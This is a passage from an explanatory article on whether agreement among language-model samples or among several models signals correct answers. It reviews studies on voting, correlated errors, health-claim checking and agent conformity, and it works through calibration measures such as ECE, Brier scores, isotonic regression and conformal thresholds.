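Weighting votes by confidence didn't solve the problem because the models were often confident in wrong answers. They were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether an answer was correct. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using those predictions to flag questions that need checking against outside sources, but they didn't test this.

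### What the four question sets can show

The researchers conclude that voting fails because the models' errors are correlated. Three of the four sets provide little support for that explanation.

On the questions about future events, single answers were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Voting among such answers would not improve accuracy even if their errors were completely independent. The result therefore shows that voting did not uncover hidden knowledge of the future, but it can't show that correlated errors were the reason.

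Humanity's Last Exam has a different problem, because its developers selected questions that leading models had failed. On a yes/no question, every model that fails gives the same wrong answer. Suppose a group of models always give the same answers and get 80 of 100 yes/no questions right. If a test keeps only the 20 they missed, a new model that matches the group on 18 of those will score 10%, and a vote among several such models could score even lower. The low scores in the table therefore suggest that these five models share errors with the screening models. They don't measure how often a majority is wrong on questions not selected for difficulty.

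The selection also makes the results for the surprisingly popular rule hard to interpret. In the main text, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that reversing the rule's choice gave 80% accuracy on the exam questions, so the rule itself was usually wrong. But in the appendix they say the rule produced large gains on this set and reduced accuracy on BoolQ. The results for individual models don't support either claim in the appendix. The rule scored between 2 points below and 5 points above a simple majority on the exam questions, and within about 2 points of it on BoolQ.

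The Com2Sense results may be an artefact. For three models, the vote was between 23 and 24 points less accurate than a single answer, which is possible only if the samples were closely split on many questions. GPT-oss-20B's majority was wrong on about 61 of the 100 questions. For 62.5% of all its samples to be right, about 39% of the samples on those 61 questions must have been right, even if every sample was right on the others. With splits that close, a new set of 25 samples would often produce a different winner. Yet the researchers report that changing the temperature changed the most common answer in only 1.5% of cases on Com2Sense. A mistake in extracting or scoring the answers would explain this better than a real effect of voting.

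On the remaining dataset, BoolQ, single answers were right 61% to 80% of the time. Voting raised accuracy by 6 points for GPT-oss-20B and 2 points for Qwen3-32B, and made almost no difference for the other three models. With 100 questions, the margin of error for each vote's accuracy is about 8 to 10 points, so these results are compatible with no benefit or a small one. But they rule out the large benefit expected if samples were independent. If each GPT-oss-20B sample independently had a 74% chance of being right on each question, a majority vote of 25 samples would be right more than 99% of the time, rather than the observed 80%.

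### Agreement about random strings

Models might agree on wrong answers because they learned the same false facts. To test whether this is the only reason, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters. They showed the models each string in place of a question and told them to choose A, B, C or D, so there was no right answer.

Some pairs of models still chose alike more often than chance predicts, with a Cohen's kappa as high as 0.35. Kappa is calculated as

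κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each choose each of four letters a quarter of the time, they should match on 25% of the strings by chance. A kappa of 0.35 would mean they match on about 51%. The pattern of which models resembled each other was similar at temperatures of 0 and 1.

A shared preference for one letter can't explain this result, because kappa adjusts for it. If two models ignored the string and both chose B 70% of the time and each of the other three letters 10% of the time, we would expect them to match on 52% of the strings by chance, and a match rate of 52% would give a kappa of 0. A positive kappa means the two models respond in similar ways to particular strings. For example, both might tend to choose C when the string contains a C, though the experiment didn't test this.

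Shared guessing habits, as well as shared false facts, can therefore make models agree. But we can't tell from the experiment how many of the matching errors on real questions arise this way. A real question gives models much more information than a random string does, and 0.35 was the highest value among the pairs, not a typical one.

### Does voting work in mathematics?

Sampling many answers helps in mathematics and programming. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that it helps because a verifier, such as a program that checks proofs or runs code, can filter out wrong answers. In their view, agreement itself doesn't identify the right one.

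This doesn't fit the results of self-consistency, the method that made voting popular. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It samples several chains of reasoning and chooses the most common final answer. They reported that it improved reasoning, even though it doesn't verify any answers, including mathematical ones that could be checked automatically. Shafayat and colleagues' training experiments also suggest that agreement can be informative in mathematics, since rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer greatly improved its accuracy before the method broke down.

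Denisov-Blanch and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and did the same for AIME, a harder competition. On MATH, the most common answer, which can be found without a verifier, was right on 74% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model. On AIME, it was right on 24% to 96%. They don't report the accuracy of single answers to the same problems, so we can't calculate how much voting helped.

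Voting may work well in mathematics because wrong answers can differ from one another. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 40% of its samples and each of six wrong answers in 10%. A single sample is right 40% of the time, but with enough samples, the right answer will almost always be the most common. On a yes/no question, the 60% of samples that are wrong would all give the same answer, which would win the vote. Yes/no questions are therefore the least favourable case for voting in this respect, although the researchers chose them partly because they considered them the most favourable.

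Wrong answers scatter more on some tests than on others, though. On the MATH problems where the most common answer was wrong, that answer accounted for 65% to 87% of all wrong samples, compared with 20% to 63% on AIME. When more than one model got a MATH problem wrong, the models settled on the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, published in October 2026, tested newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Fifteen models each answered 305 four-option questions once, at temperature 0 and without internet access. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, a difference of 19 questions.

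The researchers conclude that majority voting "does not help", but this depends on what the vote is compared with. Only four of the fifteen models did better than the vote. The models' average accuracy was 74.6%, so for someone who doesn't know which model is best, the vote was about 10 points better than picking one at random.

When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The description doesn't make clear whether this is the share of pairs of failing models that match or the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. Random guessing would give 33% on the first measure. On the second, it would give 67% when two models miss a question and 100% when only one does. The 87% is therefore hard to compare with the 60% matching rate that Kim and colleagues found for four-option questions on HELM.

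At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the researchers infer that the group "knows" the answer but that voting can't recover it. But if all fifteen had guessed at random among four options, at least one would have been right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%, of the questions, so the figure doesn't show that any of the models knew the answer.

Unanimity was much more informative than the overall result for voting suggests. All fifteen models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. Unanimous answers were therefore right at least 95% of the time, since the models may not have all given the same wrong answer on those five. On the other questions, Gemini's accuracy was between 86% and 88%. But the models were unanimous on at most 100 of the 305 questions, so a system that released only unanimous answers would have withheld answers to about two thirds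 of the questions.

Some of the hardest questions were also unfair. Two required the text of a government resolution that the models hadn't been given, and another depended on a court ruling from after their training data ended. One had a faulty option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Models also tended to miss questions whose correct answer was "both" or "none of the above", because they chose a specific option that sounded plausible.

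### Agreeing that a claim is disputed

Models can also agree on an answer that avoids taking a position. Researchers at HSE University in St Petersburg found this when they asked ten models to classify 108 health claims as true, false or disputed. Naked Science's *Ученые из России обнаружили систематические ошибки ИИ при проверке медицинской информации* describes the study, which appeared in *Scientific Reports*. The claims covered vaccination, genetically modified food, fitness, alternative medicine and vitamins, and medical specialists helped label them. The researchers varied the language, instructions and randomness, and collected about 90,000 classifications.

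The three strongest models agreed on 90 of the 108 claims, but 28 of those shared verdicts (31%) contradicted the experts. According to Naked Science, a three-model vote was right on 67.6% of all the claims, or 73 of 108. If the same three models cast that vote, it was right on 62 of the 90 claims they agreed on (68.9%) and 11 of the 18 they didn't (61%), so knowing that all three agreed would have helped a user very little in judging whether a verdict was correct.

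The models called claims disputed almost 60% of the time, although the experts had given that label to only 26% of them. One claim was that rosehip tea raises blood sugar. The experts considered this false, but the models called it disputed and explained that someone might drink the tea with sugar or honey, which the claim did not mention.

This habit seems to explain most of the shared errors. In the Russian magazine Эксперт, Dmitry Beskromny, the founder of a communications agency, says that 26 of the 28 wrong unanimous verdicts were "disputed". He was not one of the researchers, so this number is less certain than the others. If it is right, we can work out how reliable each kind of agreement was.

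The experts labelled about 28 claims as disputed, so at most 28 unanimous verdicts of "disputed" could be right. Another 26 such verdicts were wrong, so at most 28 of 54, or 52%, were right. The other unanimous verdicts, at least 36 of them, were "true" or "false", and only two were wrong.

| Unanimous verdict | Share that was right |
|---|---|
| Any | 69% |
| "Disputed" | at most 52% |
| "True" or "false" | at least 94% |

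This fits the researchers' finding, as reported by Naked Science, that models were right 87% to 96% of the time when they gave a definite verdict instead of "disputed".

Models that share a misconception have learned something false or reasoned in the same faulty way, but models that all wrongly answer "disputed" may each have information that points to the right answer and still choose the cautious option. Models can answer "disputed" to any claim, so they can converge on it even if they would make different mistakes when forced to choose. Adding more models may therefore only add more votes for "disputed".

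Calling a false claim "disputed" can do harm, because a medical myth seems more credible when it is presented as scientifically debated. But the line between "false" and "disputed" is partly a matter of judgment, so some of these errors are less clear than giving the wrong year for an event. When models agree that a claim is "disputed", a system that compares them could treat this as a failure to answer and pass the claim to a person.

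Models can also agree on a definite answer that is wrong. In *Identification of Online Health Information Using Large Pretrained Language Models*, for example, all four models tested correctly rejected the claim that eating too much sugar causes diabetes, but all four also accepted the claim that water used to wash rice can be used for beauty, which experts had judged false. Each model gave a fluent explanation in both cases.

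Disagreement can also show that a question is disputed. *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026) reports on a study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that tested six commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 225 clinical scenarios. The models recommended unnecessary tests or treatment in 5.4% of cases, mostly thyroid ultrasounds and routine electrocardiograms. Two American medical organisations give conflicting advice on ultrasounds for small thyroid nodules. In the same contested situations, one model recommended the unnecessary test less than 10% of the time and another 80% of the time. A user who compared those two would have good reason to ask a doctor, even without knowing which guideline applied.

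### Agreement through contact

The models in all these studies answered separately. When models see one another's answers, they may agree simply because they copy.

РБК-Украина's *Тысяча ИИ-моделей может "поверить" в одну ошибку* describes an experiment published in *Science Advances* that isolates this effect. The researchers formed groups of agents, each running one of ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent chose between two meaningless options, saw what the others had chosen, and could then choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instructions to follow the majority.

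Most models nevertheless moved towards the more popular option until the whole group agreed. The researchers compare this to a ferromagnet, in which atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. A small majority can grow if agents choose its option more often than the group already does. Suppose 60% of a group have chosen the first option, and agents who see this choose it 70% of the time. In the next round, about 70% will choose it. If agents who see 70% then choose it 85% of the time, the group will soon be nearly unanimous. If agents instead chose each option exactly as often as the group had, only chance would move the group towards either one.

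The largest group that could hold a consensus was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of 1,000 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents held a consensus without reaching a limit. These are older models, so the sizes may not apply to current ones.

Because neither option was right, the experiment measured conformity, not accuracy. It shows that a thousand agents can agree on an answer to a question that has no right one, but not that models would give up a correct answer they had good reasons for. If six out of ten agents first say, wrongly, that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the other four then join them, agreement rises from 60% to 100% without any new evidence. An agreement score should therefore use the answers that models gave before they saw one another's.

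When models exchange reasons rather than just votes, one model's argument can contain a fact that another had overlooked. Even then, their final answers are no longer separate evidence. РБК-Украина reports that the researchers warn that groups can get stuck in a wrong state that is hard to change, even after someone corrects the original conditions.

Keeping models apart removes only this source of dependence. *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications* asked 11 models about 31 statements from medical experts, but didn't treat their answers as independent samples because several models were related or had overlapping training data.

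### Products that display agreement

In Microsoft's Council, two models write their reports without seeing each other's work, and another model then compares them. But that model's summary might overlook a contradiction or present two compatible statements as a conflict.

A display of agreement can mislead. Consensus, a search engine for scientific papers, has a "Consensus Meter" that measures agreement among papers rather than models. It shows how many sources answer a question with "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". A reviewer at McGill University found that the graph often didn't match the written summary. When the reviewer asked whether ivermectin can treat cancer, there wasn't enough evidence in humans according to the summary, but the graph made it look as if most of the evidence favoured the drug. The reviewer saw similarly skewed graphs for other questions, including whether people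 can absorb fentanyl through the skin.

Users of a display that shows agreement between models would need separate error rates for different kinds of answer. For the health claims, the message "three out of three models agree" would appear both with verdicts that were right at least 94% of the time and with verdicts of "disputed" that were right about half the time at best.

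## How often agreeing answers are right

A developer needs a record of graded answers at a given level of agreement before telling users that answers at that level are right 90% of the time. The record applies only to the setup that produced it, because the model, temperature, number of samples and matching rule all affect the agreement score.

The developer also has to decide which answer the percentage describes. If a model answers a question correctly in 70% of its samples, the most common answer is right, but a single sample has only a 70% chance of being right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this 70% the model's expected accuracy and uses it as the target for confidence scores. An agreement score of 0.7 matches that target exactly, but it is 0.3 too low under the more common standard, where the target is 1 whenever the majority answer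 is right.

### Comparing agreement with accuracy

Suppose a model answers 200 questions five times each, and the developer grades the most common answer to each question.

| Agreement | Questions | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 (100%) | 100 | 88 | 88% |
| 4 of 5 (80%) | 50 | 36 | 72% |
| 3 of 5 (60%) | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 2 of 5 (40%) | 20 | 10 | 50% |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against agreement. If agreement were a calibrated probability, all four points would lie on the diagonal. Here the points for 80% and 100% lie below it, so agreement overstates accuracy at those levels, and the point for 40% lies above it.

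The expected calibration error (ECE), which *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) traces to a 1997 paper by Foster and Vohra, summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between agreement and accuracy, ignoring the sign and weighting each level by its number of questions:

ECE = (100 × 0.12 + 50 × 0.08 + 30 × 0 + 20 × 0.10) / 200 = 0.09

The ECE depends on how the developer groups the answers. Putting all 200 questions in one group would give an ECE of only 0.07, the difference between average agreement (83%) and overall accuracy (76%), because the gap at the lowest level partly cancels the others. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) notes that predictions can be right on average and still be miscalibrated on some subsets. The health claims were an example, since the overall accuracy of unanimous verdicts hid a large difference between "disputed" and the definite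 verdicts.

Chance also affects the ECE. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) notes that even a perfectly calibrated predictor shows some error on a finite sample. If answers with 40% agreement are right 40% of the time, a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of containing exactly eight right answers. Any other sample will show a gap between agreement and accuracy that is due to chance alone.

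The Brier score does not require grouping answers. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A unanimous wrong answer adds 1 to the sum, and a right answer with 80% agreement adds 0.04. The score for the table is 0.174. Replacing each agreement level with its observed accuracy improves the score to 0.164.

A system that attached "76%" to all 200 answers would have an ECE of 0 but a worse Brier score, 0.182, because it would give right and wrong answers the same confidence. But the Brier score is an imperfect measure of calibration, because it also improves when the model gets more questions right.

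### What happens as answers become more frequent

The early studies found that more frequent answers were more often right. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced the SimpleQA benchmark and asked several OpenAI models each question 100 times at a temperature of 1. For every model, accuracy rose with the frequency of the most common answer. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, accuracy roughly equaled that frequency. They note that Wang and colleagues, who introduced self-consistency, found a similar relationship in 2023 with a different model on mathematical word problems.

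SimpleQA makes calibration harder to judge because it includes a question only if at least one of four model replies was wrong. Most of those replies came from GPT-4 models. Suppose a GPT-4 model gives one answer 90% of the time to each of 1,000 questions, and that answer is right on 900 of them, so the model is perfectly calibrated. At least one of four replies would be wrong on about 310 of those 900 questions and on practically all of the other 100. Among the 410 questions kept, the 90% answer is right only 76% of the time. The filter would therefore make a calibrated model look overconfident, though the effect should be weaker for models whose errors differ from those of the models used to filter the questions.

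Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared three ways of turning samples into a confidence score. The first was the share of samples that gave the most common answer. The second was one minus the entropy of the answers, with the entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The third was the most common answer's share minus the runner-up's. If ten samples split five, four and one, the most common answer's share is 0.5 but its lead is only 0.1. If the other five samples all differ from one another, the share is still 0.5 but the lead is 0.4.

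The experiments used 40 samples per question on nine reasoning datasets. For GPT-4, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.119 for the winner's share and 0.114 for its lead, compared with 0.154 for the better of two methods that asked the model to state its confidence. The winner's share did best for Codex and most of the open models. All three agreement measures run from 0 to 1, but only the winner's share is easily read as a probability, and even that needs checking against graded answers.

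A larger study suggests that the result depends on the model's training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 samples per question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of samples in the largest group with that group's accuracy on trivia, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems.

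Nearly all base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. Size made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually because their samples agreed more than their accuracy justified.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the loss that training minimises, which penalises a model for giving the correct text a low probability. Suppose a model answers many two-choice questions, gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 each time and is right 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673, so training should make that correction if the model can learn it. Training that rewards preferred replies need not penalise overconfidence in the same way.

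To make the correction, a model has to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. That is plausible for a question about the capital of France but not for a long calculation. In the mathematics tests, base models that reasoned first became underconfident. Their most common answer to school problems was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the next answer. An operator who rejected every answer with less than 80% agreement would discard many correct ones.

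Lyu and colleagues, however, found that asking for an explanation before the answer improved calibration for nearly all their models. Their main measure was the Brier score, which may explain part of the conflict. Suppose a model that answers directly has 50% agreement on every question and is right half the time. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.25. With reasoning, it might have 80% agreement and be right 95% of the time. The ECE rises to 0.15 but the Brier score falls to 0.07, because the answers are much better even though the agreement percentage is a less accurate estimate of how often they are right. Both studies found that instruction tuning tends to make calibration worse.

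The medical exam study by Basdemirci and Tassoker allows a rough estimate for two newer models from different companies, Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models' error counts and kappa imply that, of the 233 questions, both were right on 220 and both were wrong on the same four. Even if they gave the same wrong answer to all four, 220 of their 224 agreed answers were right, or 98.2%, compared with 96.1% of all Gemini's answers and 96.6% of Claude's. The 95% interval for the share of agreed answers that are wrong extends to about 4.5%.

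### The same flag on easy and hard questions

How likely a warning is to be correct depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. Suppose a system flags every answer on which the samples are not unanimous, and this flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Its AUROC is then 0.80 on any set of questions where those two rates hold.

| Share of all answers that are wrong | Flagged answers that are wrong | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
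|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 40% | 73% | 14% |

In the first row, 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the flag catches 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 right answers, so only 40 of the 230 flagged answers are wrong. In the second row, it flags 320 of 400 wrong answers and 120 of 600 right ones. In general, if a share *e* of answers is wrong, and the flag catches a share *t* of wrong answers and a share *f* of right ones, the chance that a flagged answer is wrong is

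*et* / (*et* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

When a model is accurate, most flags are therefore false alarms, even if the detector works as well as before. Reviewing every flagged answer in the first case means checking 230 answers to find 40 errors. With a less accurate model, the unflagged answers are the greater danger, since one in seven is wrong even though all the samples agreed.

### Fitting a score to graded answers

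Isotonic regression is a common way to convert scores into probabilities. It assumes only that accuracy never falls as agreement rises, and finds the non-decreasing values that minimize squared error on the graded answers.

Suppose 40% of the graded answers are right at 40% agreement, 65% at 60%, 60% at 80% and 90% at 100%. Accuracy falls between 60% and 80% agreement, so the method merges those two levels. If 13 of 20 answers were right at 60% agreement and 18 of 30 at 80%, both levels get the combined rate of 31/50, or 62%. The method then estimates that the next answer with 80% agreement has a 62% chance of being right.

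Yang and colleagues applied the method to the stated confidence of three recent open models rather than to agreement. For Qwen3-8B, it improved the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.17 on trivia and from 0.47 to 0.03 on a version of SimpleQA. The second improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a fit could do well by lowering every score to nearly zero if few answers were right, without showing which ones were. GPT-4o-mini got only 9% of the original SimpleQA right, and an 8-billion-parameter model probably gets few right too.

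The number of graded answers a developer needs depends on how precisely they want to measure accuracy. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* answers is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Measuring an accuracy near 90% to within 3 percentage points takes about 385 graded answers at the agreement level being measured. If only one question in ten reaches that level, the developer needs to collect answers to nearly 4,000 questions.

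High accuracy is harder to establish. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of unanimous answers are wrong, a developer would need to grade 299 of them and find no errors. The answer key also has to be accurate enough. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have problems such as ambiguity or conflicting sources, so SimpleQA could not reliably confirm an error rate below 1%.

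### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods choose a threshold by ranking scores instead of estimating a probability. One version limits what share of its wrong answers a system releases. The developer chooses a tolerated share α and collects *n* answers graded as wrong. The threshold is the *k*th lowest error score among these answers, where *k* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down. The system releases only answers that score below the threshold.

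With 99 wrong answers and a tolerance of 10%, *k* is 10. If the next wrong answer comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It passes only if it takes one of the lowest ten, so its chance of passing is at most 10%. This limit holds even if the error score is poor, but a poor score makes the system withhold more right answers.

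A tolerance of 10% requires at least 9 wrong answers, and a tolerance of 1% requires at least 99. With fewer, *k* would be zero, and the system could not release any answers. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, finding 99 wrong ones means grading about 1,980.

The guarantee holds on average over the sets of graded answers that the developer might have drawn. If the developer's set has 99 wrong answers and the score has no ties, the share of wrong answers that the system releases could easily be from 5% to 17%. The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of released answers that are wrong. If 400 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the system releases 40 of those along with 300 right answers, about 12% of what users see is wrong.

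Ties between agreement scores cause another problem. Suppose 15 of the 99 wrong answers are self-consistent errors, with an error score of 0. The tenth lowest score among the wrong answers is then also 0, and no answer scores below it. The system therefore withholds every answer, because it can't guarantee catching 90% of errors any other way when 15% of them have the best possible score.

To limit errors among released answers, a developer can fix a threshold in advance and grade a random sample of the answers that pass it. Trying many thresholds on the same sample and keeping the one with the fewest errors would make the error rate look lower than it is, unless the calculation accounts for the number of thresholds tried.

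### When the questions or the model change

These methods assume that future answers resemble the graded ones. If they don't, a probability fitted to agreement can be inaccurate even if the flag still catches the same share of errors. In the base-rate example, a developer who graded the easier questions would label unanimous answers "98.7% right", but on the harder questions, answers with that label would be right only 86% of the time.

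The conformal threshold depends only on the scores of wrong answers, so it remains valid after that change, but not if the wrong answers themselves change. Suppose 8 of the 99 graded errors are self-consistent, so the threshold is above 0. If a new version of the model repeats 30% of its errors in every sample, at least 30% of its errors will pass a threshold meant to let through 10%.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration varied between tasks and between models. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on school mathematics but overconfident on harder competition problems. A correction fitted to the school problems would raise the confidence scores and so worsen the overconfidence on the harder ones. They also compared three models built on Mistral-7B. The one trained on example answers remained fairly well calibrated, but one trained further on which of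 two replies people preferred did not. A provider's update could therefore invalidate a record of graded answers even if the model's name stayed the same.

Changing the language can affect a model's error rate more than it affects a detector's ability to find those errors. Datta and colleagues asked Llama-70B for the capital of Irion County, Texas. It correctly answered Mertzon in English and German but gave other places in Hindi and Bengali. Across their tests, task accuracy often fell several times as much as the detectors' performance. A stable detector is useful for ranking answers, but a threshold chosen in English can let through many more errors in Bengali because more of the answers are wrong.

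Datta and colleagues also trained a classifier on the models' internal states in English and tested it in the other languages. It did poorly, but adding graded answers in the target language to the training reduced the problem. This is a good reason to collect some graded answers in each language before relying on an agreement threshold, although the experiment didn't test such thresholds.

### How many samples to draw

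A small number of samples makes agreement look higher than it is. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, its true agreement is 50%, but the more common answer among five samples always makes up at least 60% of them. Its average share is 69%, and all five samples match in one case out of 16. So if a developer builds a table of accuracy by agreement level using five samples per question, the table won't fit agreement scores calculated from twenty samples.

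Measuring the model's behaviour on a single question takes many samples. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the number needed to measure its expected accuracy to within a margin ε, with 95% confidence in the worst case:

*k* ≈ 1.96² / (4ε²)

A margin of error of 10 percentage points requires 96 samples, and a margin of 5 points requires 384. The study used 100 for each question. A developer can use far fewer if the graded record has the same number of samples per question, because the observed accuracy when four of five answers agree already includes the noise from drawing only five. Extra samples mainly help separate right answers from wrong ones.

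Lyu and colleagues found that this benefit levels off. In tests with GPT-3.5-turbo, the Brier score improved sharply over the first few samples and usually stopped improving after 15 to 20. They suggest three to five samples when the budget is limited. More samples helped on three of the four datasets in that test.

The number of samples can also vary by question. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) estimate semantic entropy and the uncertainty of that estimate, and draw another sample only while the uncertainty is too large. They also use the probabilities of the answers already drawn. If the first answer has a probability of 0.95, its meaning must have at least that probability, so the entropy is probably low and a second sample would add little. On average, their method needed 59% as many samples as the original method for the same AUROC, or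 about six instead of ten. The full method requires access to the model's probabilities. The saving applies to ranking answers by risk.
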